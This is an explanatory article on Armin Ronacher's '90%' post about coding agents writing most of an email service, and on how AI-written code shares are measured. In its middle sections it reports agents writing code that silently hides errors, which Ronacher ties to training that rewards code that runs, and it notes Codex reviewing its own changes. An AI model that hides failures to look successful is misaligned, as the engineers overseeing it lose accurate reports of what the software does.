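# Armin Ronacher's post "90%": what it means for AI to write most of a program

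## What the post claimed, and about which code

On 29 September 2025, the Austrian programmer Armin Ronacher published a blog post titled "90%", in which he reported that AI had written more than 90% of the code in one piece of software at a company he had recently started. Other programmers were quoting the post within days, largely because Ronacher had a long public record as an engineer and was describing his own project, while most such figures at the time came from companies selling AI tools.

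The 90% figure is an AI-written share, meaning the fraction of a program's lines that a model produced and no person typed. It doesn't show who decided what the program should do or who checked that it did. Ronacher designed the system himself and read every line.

### From sceptic to daily user

Ronacher created Flask, a widely used toolkit for building websites in the programming language Python, and Jinja, the template engine Flask depends on. He then spent ten years at Sentry, a company whose software collects reports of crashes and other faults from its customers' programs. When he left at the end of March 2025, he recalled in *I'm Leaving Sentry* (2025) that the system receiving those reports had grown from a few thousand requests per second, when he and his colleagues started, to well over a million. The component in "90%" is also a server that receives messages from outside and has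 to keep running, so Ronacher was supervising AI on a kind of problem he already knew well.

Ronacher adopted AI slowly. The earliest post in his index *Entries tagged "ai"* dates from February 2023 and is titled "I Think AI Would Kill my Wife". By January 2025 he was writing about a model as a newly hired intern. In April or May he developed what he later called a growing obsession with Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, and on 4 June he published the essay *AI Changes Everything* (2025). He wrote there that he came from "a world of deterministic things" as an engineer and had needed time to accept "the messiness of what agents are doing". Within two months he had gone from spending most of his working time in Cursor, a code editor with a language model built in, to mostly using Claude Code, "almost entirely hands-off".

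Claude Code is a coding agent, a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and reacts to the results in a loop. Suppose a programmer asks for a way to list every email that failed to arrive. The agent searches the project for the code that stores emails, writes a new function, and runs the compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can execute. If the compiler reports an error, the agent adds the error text to the model's next input and edits the file again. It then runs the test suite, the automatic checks that the program must pass, and tries to fix whatever fails. The loop can run for many minutes and change a dozen files without the programmer typing anything. Older assistants mostly suggested the next line or block, and a person accepted or rejected each suggestion.

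When programmers hand most tasks to such a tool, AI almost inevitably writes a large share of the code, because their own effort goes into instructions and corrections, which are not lines of the program.

In June, Ronacher described the change in terms of time gained rather than lines of code or speed. He asked himself whether he now programmed faster and answered "Not really", but estimated that he had gained 30% more time in his day. He would give the agent instructions, read a book, then review the changes. Code review means reading a proposed change to judge whether it is correct and fits the system. This step separates his routine from vibe coding, which is making software by describing it to a model, with little or no reading of the code.

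In *A Year Of Vibes* (December 2025), Ronacher objected to the word "agent" because he thought agency and responsibility should stay with humans, but admitted he had no better word.

### The forecast behind the number

The figure of 90 per cent was contentious well before Ronacher used it as a title. On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, where the host asked him about jobs and he took programming as his example. According to the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that the world was not far from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added more cautiously that within twelve months the share might rise to "essentially all of the code".

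Amodei immediately qualified this. A programmer would still have to specify the conditions, decide on the overall design, fit the new code to code that others had written, and judge whether a design was secure. As long as people did these tasks better than AI, he expected AI to make them more productive. But he expected AI systems to eventually take over these tasks too, which he called "all those little islands".

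He never said which code he meant. It could have been all the code in the world, the code at companies that already used agents heavily, or the code at Anthropic. He introduced the forecast with the words "what we are finding", which hints that he was drawing on Anthropic's own experience. Fortune (2025) chose the broadest reading, reporting that week that AI would write 90% "of all the code produced". It included the qualification about programmers, but below an opening about thousands of lost jobs.

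Ronacher's post is very weak evidence about whether the forecast came true. On the broad reading, the forecast covers an enormous and mostly private body of code, while the post is one engineer's account of one project. Its title was easy to take as a verdict on the forecast because the post appeared nineteen days after 10 September, which was six months from the speech.

The post did bear on one reason for distrusting the 90% figure, which was that Amodei's company sells the tools that would do the writing. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, linked to the post on the day it appeared and wrote that the idea had come mostly from people selling AI tooling, and only in recent months from much more credible sources. Conffab's *90%* (2025), a commentary published four days after the post, agreed about the sellers but also complained that sceptics often spoke from belief,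 with little experience of the tools.

Ronacher was a better witness in this respect, but he still had a stake. His new company built its business on AI, though in September 2025 it did not sell coding tools. That December, he warned readers that many people who published views on coding agents had a financial interest in one of them. By April 2026, his company had acquired Pi, an open-source coding agent. It is therefore safer to cite him as an independent user of coding agents for the September post than for anything he wrote after the acquisition.

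### The email service and the company

The component is a service that mainly sends and receives email. It is written in Go, a programming language from Google that is popular for web servers. Other programs use it by sending requests to a set of web addresses, called a REST API, or through Python and TypeScript client libraries, which provide ready-made functions for those requests. Claude also built the generator that produces these libraries, which Ronacher said in his December review was "partly out of curiosity, partly because it felt easy enough". He estimated the whole component at about 40,000 lines, including configuration. That is much larger than a demonstration but small compared with the systems of large software companies, which can have millions of lines. If the 90% applies to all 40,000 lines, Ronacher typed fewer than 4,000 of them.

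He explained the choice of Go as a pragmatic compromise in The Pragmatic Engineer's podcast interview *Python, Go, Rust, TypeScript and AI with Armin Ronacher* (8 October 2025). A big part of his work at the company was parsing emails. He thought JavaScript was poorly suited to that, and that Python was well suited but might not scale. He considered Rust, which he had helped introduce at Sentry, too slow to compile and too demanding of precision for a young company that changes its code every day.

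In the same interview, Ronacher mentioned that the company also had a small data pipeline in Python. The 90% figure, as he worded it, does not cover the pipeline.

The project suited agents in at least one way, because it was new and they had no long history of other people's decisions to discover and respect. The company then consisted of Ronacher and a co-founder, who had only just started hiring, plus what he jokingly called an "army of interns", meaning AI agents. His 90% figure is little guide to how much of the code AI could write for an engineer adding features to a fifteen-year-old banking system.

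In September Ronacher called the firm only "my new company". He introduced it by name on 27 January 2026, in *Colin and Earendil* (2026). He and Colin Daymond Hanna, who met in Vienna, had founded Earendil in 2025, according to AI Engineer's *Earendil*. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Earendil's charter mentions crafting software and open protocols and strengthening human agency. In April 2026 the company introduced Lefos, an AI assistant that people use by email, which would explain why its founders needed a mail service so early.

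### The wording of the claim

Ronacher wrote that for "the infrastructure component I started at my new company", "I'm probably north of ...". This is an estimate, and he did not say whether he measured it or judged from memory how little he had typed. He also did not say how to count lines that a model wrote and he then altered, or generated client libraries. Different answers could move the number by several points, perhaps more. Still, he was the person best placed to make the estimate, and it is hard to see how he could have been wrong that agents produced nearly all the text. He explained the remainder by saying there were "certain things I don't let the AI do", in a passage that jsr6720 quotes in *90/10 rule on AI code*.

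The subtitle is less specific than the text. On the front page of his blog, *Armin Ronacher's Thoughts and Writings*, it reads "AI is writing 90% of the code I was in charge of", which could cover everything he supervised. Conffab's commentary shows how quickly the broader claim spread. Conffab quoted the opening paragraph, which mentions the single component, but the picture at the top included the subtitle, and Conffab ended by telling readers to pay attention to the subtitle's claim.

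Ronacher distinguished his own experience from the general prediction. He wrote "I don't know" about whether AI would write 90% of all code, then added that "for me, on this project, the answer is already yes". Ball highlighted the "I don't know" passage in issue 56 of the weekly newsletter *Joy & Curiosity*. In the post's opening paragraph, Ronacher likewise granted that there were "still good reasons to doubt that AI will write all code", but said that his own situation had come close to it.

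He also wrote, "I don't want to convince you". His tone had changed markedly since June, when he compared AI to the steam engine and urged readers to meet it with curiosity. That essay drew complaints that he brushed criticism aside, and within a week he published a reply, *GenAI Criticism and Moral Quandaries* (2025). The September post is easier to defend because it claims less. One honestly reported case is enough to show that an experienced engineer could build a service of this size with agents producing nearly all of its lines, but it would take many more to show how many other engineers could do the same, and on what kinds of software.

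Some have since appeared, though these are also individual reports. In July 2026, bentsukun (2026), a programmer writing on a personal blog, reported writing almost no code by hand at work any more, apart from quick edits and configuration changes. At the start of that year, bentsukun would not have believed this.

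## How Ronacher divided the work with the agents, and where they failed

On the strongest reading of Ronacher's position, engineers are worth employing because they decide what a system consists of, judge whether a piece of code belongs in it, and answer for the result when it breaks. Agents can do nearly all the typing while engineers keep those duties. In June 2025 Ronacher compared himself to an engineering lead with a "virtual programmer intern", and a lead who approves an intern's change has to answer for it if it breaks something. In October he told The Pragmatic Engineer that he felt the same when programming with Claude, "even if I physically write less code".

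This only works if the engineer really does the deciding and judging. The most detailed record of how Ronacher did both is the transcript of a video walk-through, *Agentic Coding Questions and Current Workflow*. The transcript is undated and doesn't name the speaker, but the speaker demonstrates a programmable email inbox in Go, with generated Python and TypeScript clients, and answers a question about why it needs 30,000 lines of Go. The speaker is almost certainly Ronacher, and the inbox is almost certainly the service from "90%".

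### Design decisions

Ronacher chose Go partly with agents in mind. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that he had an agent write one type of program ten times in each of several languages and checked how often the result passed. Go did much better than Python or Rust. He thought this was because Go's abstractions are thin, so most of what a program does is visible in its text. He gave no scores, and ten attempts at one type of program is a small test.

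Ronacher settled the API specification before the code behind it. The specification is a single file, api.yaml, that lists every request the service accepts and the data that goes in and out. A generator turns it into Go type definitions and a server skeleton, which the agents then fill in. He came to this arrangement "after some iteration". It lets him define the service's interface in a file short enough to read, and the Go compiler will reject much of the code that departs from it.

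For the database, Ronacher favoured plain SQL, the standard database query language, over an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that writes the queries for the programmer. huizhou92, in *Why Go Might Be a Better Language Than Python for AI Agent*, reports that Ronacher referred to Cal Henderson, formerly chief technology officer of Flickr and Slack, who advocated writing SQL directly because ORMs eventually hit their limits. In *The Friction Is Your Judgment*, a conference talk she gave with Ronacher in April 2026, Earendil engineer Cristina Poncela Cubeiro argued that an ORM hides the intent of a query, so an agent can't see that intent or respect it.

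Plain SQL helps the human reviewer in the same way. In the walk-through, Ronacher noticed that an agent had put a left join into a query, so it would now return an access key even if no customer account matched it. He worked out why the join was there, wondered whether the query really ran all the time, and remembered that he had meant to cache the result.

The rest of his setup was ordinary. One command started the server, restarted it after each edit and collected all the logs in one place. He could drop a test email into a folder and the system would process it right away. He thought this quick feedback mattered far more than elaborate instructions to the agent, and his own instruction file was mostly a list of commands.

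### One change from idea to review

The walk-through covers a single backend change. Each customer of the service is a "tenant", and each API key (a secret code that a program sends with its requests) gave access to one tenant. Ronacher wanted an internal key that could create tenants and act for existing ones.

Ronacher began by typing half-formed thoughts into a file called plan.md and telling Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, not to implement anything yet. The discussion raised a security concern, because some existing queries assumed there was only one tenant and might misbehave with a key that could reach several. He also had to decide how the service would know which tenant an internal key was acting for. If the service stored that choice centrally, the key could serve only one tenant at a time. He first thought a temporary signed key for each tenant would be over-engineering, but later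 thought it wouldn't take much work. He finally chose to have the client name the tenant in a header, a labelled line sent with each request. He said he didn't really care what Codex answered at this stage, because thinking the problem through had already helped.

He let Codex write code only after that, and he limited it to adding the new type of key and the rules for which requests would accept it. Codex was not to change the client libraries or create new requests yet. It was slow, so while he waited, he had Claude build a mailbox screen in a separate copy of the project, where the agents couldn't overwrite each other's files.

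Ronacher started reading the changes before Codex had finished, and found a fault in the database migration, a script that changes the structure of the database. Codex had put the change and the commands to reverse it in the same file. His migration system doesn't support this, so running the file would have made the change and then undone it. Codex kept making this mistake, and he hadn't found a way to prevent it. Codex would have overwritten any correction he made while it was running, so he wrote the complaint in plan.md and handed over his notes at the end.

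Before merging code, Ronacher ran a formatter, since Codex often stripped the tabs out of Go code, and had Codex look for leftovers such as unused imports. He then opened a pull request, a set of proposed code changes to be checked before they join the main program. Codex reviewed every pull request, including those with code it had written itself, so the review was not always independent. He also preferred Codex for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. For new code he still leaned towards Claude, which got to the implementation sooner, and in the October interview he described using Claude to debug the live system.

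Ronacher reviewed backend changes "very, very carefully", but he largely left unread the changes to a web interface that only he used, for debugging. He sent Claude's mailbox screen to Codex for review without looking at it himself, reasoning that it touched no backend code and so shouldn't be able to break authentication. He also described the generated Python client as vibe coded. So, at least by the time of the video, his claim to have reviewed every line was true of the backend but not of the whole project.

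His own review could fail too. In the April talk he recalled being frustrated to find code that didn't work in production, then learning that he had committed it himself with an agent's help.

### What he kept from the agents

In the passage that jsr6720 quotes, Ronacher said he withheld certain tasks from the agents because he knew he would never be able to sign off on the AI's version. He paid close attention to architecture, code layout and database interaction, and called himself "incredibly opinionated". In the interview, he also mentioned code that he and his co-founder produced without agents, with a lot of deliberate effort.

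Ronacher doesn't name particular functions in either remark, but the April talk shows more clearly where he thought a person had to decide. A database migration that is harmless on a small test database can lock a large table in production, so somebody has to know how much data is there. Permission changes are risky because teams often don't document who should have access to what. An agent may still write either kind of change, as Codex did in the walk-through, but Ronacher wanted a person to make the judgment.

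Most of the code needed much less thought. He guaranteed The Pragmatic Engineer that agents had written "more than 80%" of the code he considered the foundation of the company's work, a more cautious figure than the one in "90%" but compatible with it. Much of this code was request handlers and specifications. They had to look nice, pass the tests and follow his architecture, but he thought they contained very little information.

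The company also had a prototype that got almost none of this supervision. Ronacher's co-founder, who doesn't have a technical role, also used Claude and Codex, and Ronacher told The Pragmatic Engineer about an entire code base that he basically didn't look at. It was meant to test whether a core feature gave users the right experience. He described it as "just vibes" and said it worked but wasn't pretty.

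He held the email service to a different standard. According to the post, its comments were in his style and often absent, and it had no stray files, duplicate implementations or emojis all over the place. Agents readily leave that kind of clutter behind if nobody objects. Conffab quotes him as saying that he had approached the project differently from his first experiments with AI. Since the company used the same families of tools for the prototype, his supervision probably accounts for most of the difference in tidiness, though a prototype also has less need to be tidy.

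### Where the agents saved time

The agents were particularly useful for research. Ronacher wrote that some things that would once have taken him a day or two to figure out now took 10 to 15 minutes, because an agent could build one or two working versions of a solution in his own code for him to try. He could easily throw away any version he didn't like.

Agents also worked well for cloud setup. One of his production endpoints was failing from a chain of three mistakes, starting with a permission error at Amazon Web Services, and he couldn't see them all at once. He estimated that debugging it himself would have taken at least two hours. Claude did a lot of the work while he got on with something else, although he still had to paste in extracts from the logs. He had also moved one service to Pulumi, a tool for setting up cloud machines through code, and Claude built him a control system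 for viewing its logs. Agents were good at reproducing bugs too, a job he had always hated. He would ask for a single function that triggered the fault on every call.

Some of these savings came from tools he would otherwise never have built. At Sentry, he and his colleagues had spent about three weeks on a basic visualiser for comparing two versions of an algorithm. He was certain that Claude could now produce a better-looking one in 30 minutes. He had not redone the job to test this estimate, but it is believable because a visualiser is easy to check by eye and does little harm if it breaks.

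An agent, probably Claude, successfully wrote a Go parser for winmail.dat files, which Microsoft Outlook sometimes uses to pack attachments, by working from an existing Python parser. Ronacher concluded that the result was a derived work of the Python code even though a machine had written it, and he added the licence to his list of things to clarify before release.

### Duplicate code and heavy abstractions

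jsr6720, in *real take on the 90% AI coding hype*, quotes Ronacher's bluntest warning, about "how bad the code from these agents can be if you're not careful". He granted that agents understood system architecture, but they "can't keep the whole picture in scope", and so they would rebuild things that already existed.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a large project the agent searches for files that look relevant and reads those. Suppose the service already has a function, normalizeAddress, that tidies email addresses, and the agent searches for "clean email". It finds nothing and writes a second function, and all the tests pass. Months later somebody fixes a bug in one function, but the other still has it. Each duplicate also makes the project larger, which makes the next one more likely.

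Ronacher was still describing this fault in April 2026, so that spring's newer models had not fixed it. Poncela Cubeiro said that agents did better on libraries, which have a well-defined problem and a narrow interface, than on products, where billing, permissions and the user interface affect one another. Earendil had responded by requiring every function to have a unique name, so that a search gives one clear result, and by keeping all SQL in one place.

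Ronacher also complained of abstractions "completely inappropriate for the scale of the problem". An abstraction is a layer of code that hides details behind a more general interface. An agent that has to save one kind of file in one place might write a storage framework with interchangeable parts. A large company may need that framework, but a small team now has to maintain five files instead of one function. Ordinary tests won't catch the problem, because the framework may work correctly. The right amount of abstraction depends partly on the company's plans, which an agent usually can't find in the code.

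### Errors that stay hidden

Agents also tend to write code that hides errors. Ronacher's example in the April talk was a program that reads its settings from a configuration file. If the agent's code can't read the file, it uses default settings. Suppose the file specifies which database to use, and somebody misspells the file's name during an update. The program starts normally but connects to the default database. In Ronacher's account, the engineer may discover the problem only two hours later, when the program has already written records with wrong data. If the program had stopped at once with an error message, the engineer could have corrected the name in a minute.

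He blamed this on training, which rewards models for producing code that runs and for making progress. A default value lets the program continue. He added that agents lack the discomfort that discourages human engineers from writing such code. This is plausible, but he was speaking from experience and had not measured it. Human programmers are not very careful about errors either. In the interview, he doubted that even Sentry's own code reported errors better than other code, because good error reporting takes deliberate effort.

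The walk-through contains a similar case from the email service. Codex had written a function that helps decide what a key may access, and the function checked whether the object it belonged to existed. Ronacher called this check nonsense. Nobody should call the function without that object, and he thought the program should crash if somebody did. Another check handled keys with no type, which could not exist if the migration was correct. Such checks can keep a program running after something has gone badly wrong.

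Earendil later banned bare catch-alls, code that intercepts every error whatever its cause. Poncela Cubeiro had planned to show one in the April talk, but an agent had already found and corrected it. Agents can evidently apply such a rule once someone writes it down.

### Goroutines and the rate limiter

Rules are harder to write for code that does many things at once. Servers often use threads, separate sequences of instructions that the operating system can run side by side. Go programs use goroutines, which are similar but use far fewer resources and are scheduled across threads by Go itself, so one program can have many thousands of them. In a passage that Willison quotes, Ronacher wrote that the AI "doesn't fully comprehend threading or goroutines", and that agents make it easy to build systems that appear to work correctly but have "unclear runtime behavior".

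For example, the email service notifies other programs of new messages by sending requests to their web addresses. Suppose an agent starts a goroutine for each notification without setting a time limit. If the receiving program accepts the connection but never responds, the goroutine may wait forever. At ten a minute, 14,400 stuck goroutines would accumulate in a day, each holding some memory, and the server may fail long after anyone last changed the code.

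Ronacher gave the example of asking an agent to build a rate limiter, which caps how many requests each client can send in a given period, such as 100 a minute. He wrote that it "worked" (the scare quotes are his) but "lacked jitter and used poor storage decisions".

Jitter is a random variation in timing that stops many machines from acting at the same moment. Without it, the limiter can postpone an overload instead of preventing it. Suppose 6,000 clients have used up their allowance, and the limiter gives them all the same retry time, 12:01:00. All 6,000 requests then arrive in the same second. A server that handles 500 requests a second needs 12 seconds to work through them. Clients that give up after five seconds may send their requests again, which makes the queue longer.

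If each client adds a random delay of between 0 and 60 seconds, the average falls to 6,000 / 60 = 100 requests a second. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10, so even the busiest second will probably have fewer than 130 requests. However, the average client waits 30 seconds longer. A 20-second spread would cut the average extra wait to 10 seconds but raise the average load to about 300 requests a second, which this server could still handle. To choose between them, an engineer has to know the server's capacity and how long its clients can reasonably wait.

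Poor storage can do just as much damage, because a limiter has to track how many requests each client has sent. If every server keeps its own count in memory, a service with four servers may let a client send 400 requests a minute when the limit is 100, and restarting a server wipes its counts. If the limiter writes each count to the main database, every request adds a database write, perhaps including the requests it refuses. The database then gets the most extra work during the surges that the limiter should protect it from. Two requests that arrive together can also both read a count of 99 and both get through as the hundredth.

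A basic test would probably miss all of this. It would have one client send 101 requests and check that the limiter accepts the first 100 and refuses the last. Then it would move the clock forward a minute and check that the client can send again. The agent's limiter could pass every step, because a single client can't cause a stampede, and a test on one server can't show that several servers keep separate counts. A test with thousands of simulated clients and several servers could expose both faults. An agent could write that test too, but somebody would have to think to ask for it.

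Ronacher called the faults "Easy to fix if you know rate limiters, dangerous if you don't." Willison agreed, and argued that the tools let programmers apply their expertise at a higher level rather than replacing them. One flawed component can't show how often agents make such mistakes. A later model may well add jitter without being told to, but an engineer who had never heard of jitter would not know to check whether it had.

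## What a 90% share of the lines measures

Willison trusted the post largely because Ronacher wrote it. He listed Ronacher's open-source projects and wrote that when Ronacher says something like this "it's worth paying attention". With that record, Ronacher would risk his reputation among the people best able to notice if he exaggerated.

Earendil's later acquisition of Pi makes Ronacher's independence less clear. In *Mario and Earendil* (2026), he mentions "a year of distance collaboration" before Pi's creator, Mario Zechner, joined the company, so he may already have been developing a commercial interest in Pi when he wrote "90%". But that interest is not in large line counts. He praised Zechner for not confusing "velocity with progress" and worried about people using AI to produce slop faster. "90%" also contains warnings about bad code that someone trying to sell a product would probably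 have left out.

The 90% figure is believable, but it may still measure very little. Sceptical readers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, thought 40,000 lines was a lot for an email service, and that models write verbosely, which inflates their share. They also objected that the share of lines AI writes doesn't measure its share of the program's value, and asked where all the new products were if agents helped so much.

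### How the count changes the share

The post partly answers the complaint about size. The 40,000 lines include configuration, and Ronacher reported that the code was uncluttered. But he had no hand-written version to compare it with, so no one can say whether a careful engineer would have needed 40,000 lines or 15,000.

The percentage also depends on how generated code is counted. Consider a hypothetical project of 40,000 lines, of which a person typed 4,000. If the other 36,000 are all credited to the model, the AI-written share is 36,000 / 40,000 = 90%. Now suppose 15,000 of those 36,000 lines are generated client libraries and configuration. Leaving them out of the total lowers the share to 21,000 / 25,000 = 84%. Keeping them in the total but not crediting them to the model lowers it to 21,000 / 40,000 = 52.5%.

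The share can fall when the program improves. If the engineer deletes 10,000 redundant lines that agents wrote, the share drops from 90% (36,000 of 40,000 lines) to about 87% (26,000 of 30,000).

### What Anthropic and Google count

In October 2025, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that his forecast of 90% was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams".

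*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputed the claim that month. It estimated that the company-wide share was nearer 50% of lines merged into a code base that other employees might use, with only a minority of teams at around 90%. Counting all code that was at all useful, including single-use scripts, would bring the share closer to 90%. The post based these estimates on public statements and private conversations with employees, but they show how both sides could cite a defensible number.

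Anthropic has since published a better-defined figure in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's code base as of May 2026. According to a footnote, the leadership's higher estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code, and the lines not credited to Claude include automatically generated code that no person typed. Anthropic's method is therefore close to the one that gives 52.5% in the hypothetical project, and its 80% may represent a larger role for AI than someone else's 90%.

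Google's figure covers only new code, not the huge body of code the company already had. Ronacher's component was new, so his figure covers all of its code. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share at 75%, and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* gives earlier figures of 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025. Pichai described the code as AI-generated and "approved by engineers", as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. That description covers a function an agent wrote alone and, possibly, a line an engineer accepted from an autocomplete tool.

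The figure most like Ronacher's comes from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. According to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026), Cherny said in January 2026 that AI had written 100% of his code for more than two months. However, Cherny was using his own company's product, and Willison valued Ronacher's report because Ronacher was not.

### How verbose the agents are

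Ronacher concedes much of the objection about verbosity when he warns about duplicate code, but he doesn't say in the post how many duplicates he removed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) measures how much redundant code agents produce when nobody removes it.

The benchmark has 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. In one, the agent builds a tool for searching Python files, then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, and later Go, Rust and Java. At each stage the agent sees the new requirements and the code it has already written, but not the tests. The requirements specify only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design and has to build on it in later stages.

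Orlanski and colleagues defined verbosity as the fraction of lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines. Agent code averaged 0.44 across 15 models, compared with 0.19 in 473 open-source Python repositories.

For every 100 lines that the measure does not flag, the agents' programs contain about 179 lines in total (100 / 0.56) and the human repositories about 123 (100 / 0.81), so the agents' programs are about 45% longer, not 2.3 times as long. Even 45% probably overstates the padding, because one copy of any duplicated code has to stay. In the hypothetical project without its libraries and configuration, correcting for this extra length would reduce the agents' 21,000 lines to about 14,500 and their share from 84% to 78%. Verbosity could make 90% an overestimate of the agents' share of the work, but in the original 40,000-line project that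 share would fall to half only if nine of their lines did as much work as one of the engineer's.

Verbosity rose during 75.5% of the runs. Most of the increase came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of the other wasteful patterns hardly changed. An instruction to avoid such code helped from the start. With GPT 5.5, the best performer, the instruction cut average verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human level, but the share of stages where the program passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Such instructions generally didn't stop the code from getting worse as the agents extended it.

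Unlike in these runs, Ronacher read his service's backend code and could reject a duplicate before the agents built on it. The results are good evidence of what he had to guard against, but we can't infer much from them about what was left in his code.

Studies of real projects disagree about how much agents damage code quality. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that complexity rose by 26.7% after projects adopted agents, even among those with structured practices for using them. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), a study of Java repositories, found that code volume grew 12.8% more in projects with agents than in comparable projects, with no detectable change in the number of architectural smells, which are signs of poor large-scale design. The number of smells per line therefore fell, but only because there were more lines.

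### Lines and value

Ronacher told The Pragmatic Engineer that much of the agents' code contained very little information, which comes close to conceding that the amount of code doesn't measure its value. Similarly, one commenter on the LessWrong post said that Claude wrote more than 90% of their lines, but that it did something interesting on its own that reached production without heavy rewriting perhaps 10% of the time.

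Managers can't easily put a value on the lines either. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organisation whose AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase. The person interviewed there had no way to work out what those lines were worth in money.

Time saved has a similar weakness as a measure. A quickly built visualiser, like the one Ronacher had in mind, saves three weeks only if somebody would otherwise have spent three weeks building it. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that engineers without AI would build less, or build differently, so the time needed to reproduce their output by hand is only an upper bound on the time saved.

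METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to separate the two in a survey of 349 technical workers. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR warned that even these estimates may be too high, because developers in its early-2025 experiment overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average.

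In that experiment, which randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR (2026) ran a larger version from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers who returned from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

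Both results are consistent with AI having no effect on speed, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the cases where AI helped most. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but could not say how much.

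Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used line counts to estimate gains in productivity from AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The company called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In Kwa's simplest model, researchers used to spend a fraction β of their time coding, now produce M times as much code, and get no help with their other work. Their total output then grows by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that is √8, or about 2.8.

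If AI code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, M falls to about 4.4 and the result to about 2.1. The 1.83 is a rough figure from ten developers in METR's first experiment, with a confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa's central estimate was a gain of about 2.5 times, though colleagues at METR disagreed. Even on this fairly optimistic account, most of the eightfold increase in code does not lead to more research.

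"90%" doesn't answer the question about products, because it describes a piece of infrastructure at Earendil, which had not yet announced anything. The company introduced Lefos about six months later, but one launch isn't enough to tell whether agents made it happen sooner.

Larger studies find more software, but much less than the growth in code would suggest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Successive generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180%, while the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. App marketplaces gained a moderate number of new apps, but total usage did not increase.

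In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Chen and Stratton found a similar gap inside companies. They used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that had adopted AI tools with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents increased lines added by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but had no statistically significant effect on the number of tasks or projects finished. The estimates rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%, and the tasks do not seem to have become larger. Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

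## Whether a person must still read the code

If code review delays finished work, one obvious remedy is for people to read less of the code. Ronacher ruled this out in "90%", but other experienced engineers came to think that tests and other agents could replace most of the reading.

On 11 October 2025, twelve days after linking to Ronacher's post, Willison (2025) wrote that he was starting to think a key skill was knowing when not to review every line closely, and that this felt "deeply uncomfortable". By May 2026, he admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that he no longer reviewed every line even of his production code, because the agents had become more reliable.

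### More code than people can read

In December 2025 Ronacher wrote that he had not managed to "give in to the machine" and still reviewed a lot. But he had seen some people do well without so much review, and didn't yet know how to reason about that. He also found pull requests poorly suited to agents' work. They show the final changes but not the prompts or failed attempts behind them, so a reviewer who finds an odd line can't tell whether the engineer asked for it.

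By February 2026, Ronacher was more worried about the volume of code to review. In *The Final Bottleneck*, he argued that writing code had always been slower than reviewing it, and that agents had reversed this (Ronacher, 2026). Suppose a team can carefully review 20 pull requests a day and its agents produce 30. After 50 working days, 500 are waiting, and many no longer fit the main program because it has changed since they were written. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 open pull requests at the time. One remedy he described was to accept fewer pull requests. Pi, for example, automatically closed those from people its maintainers didn't already trust.

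Ronacher didn't think agents could take over the final review, because machines cannot be accountable. Somebody has to answer for the program, and he thought that person had to understand it. The need to understand it is easier to dispute, since a head of engineering already answers for a lot of code that only other people have read. Ronacher partly conceded this by comparing software to textile mills, where the factory replaced bad cloth and the weaver no longer answered for it. That arrangement suits products that are easy to replace, unlike a customer's lost email.

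Reading all the code is already impractical at some companies. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported in March that code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and that customers said many pull requests were only skimmed. Anthropic was launching a review product, so it had a reason to stress the problem. But the number of changes merged at Anthropic also grew, from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, according to figures that Willison (2026) quotes. If a person needed ten minutes to review each change, 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 625 people.

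Some engineers probably also overstate how much they read. Reece (2026), a developer who blogs, quoted Matt Birchler's bet that at least 80% of people who say they read every line don't. Birchler was only guessing, but Reece added that he was skimming more than he had in February and no longer read unit tests.

### Understanding the system

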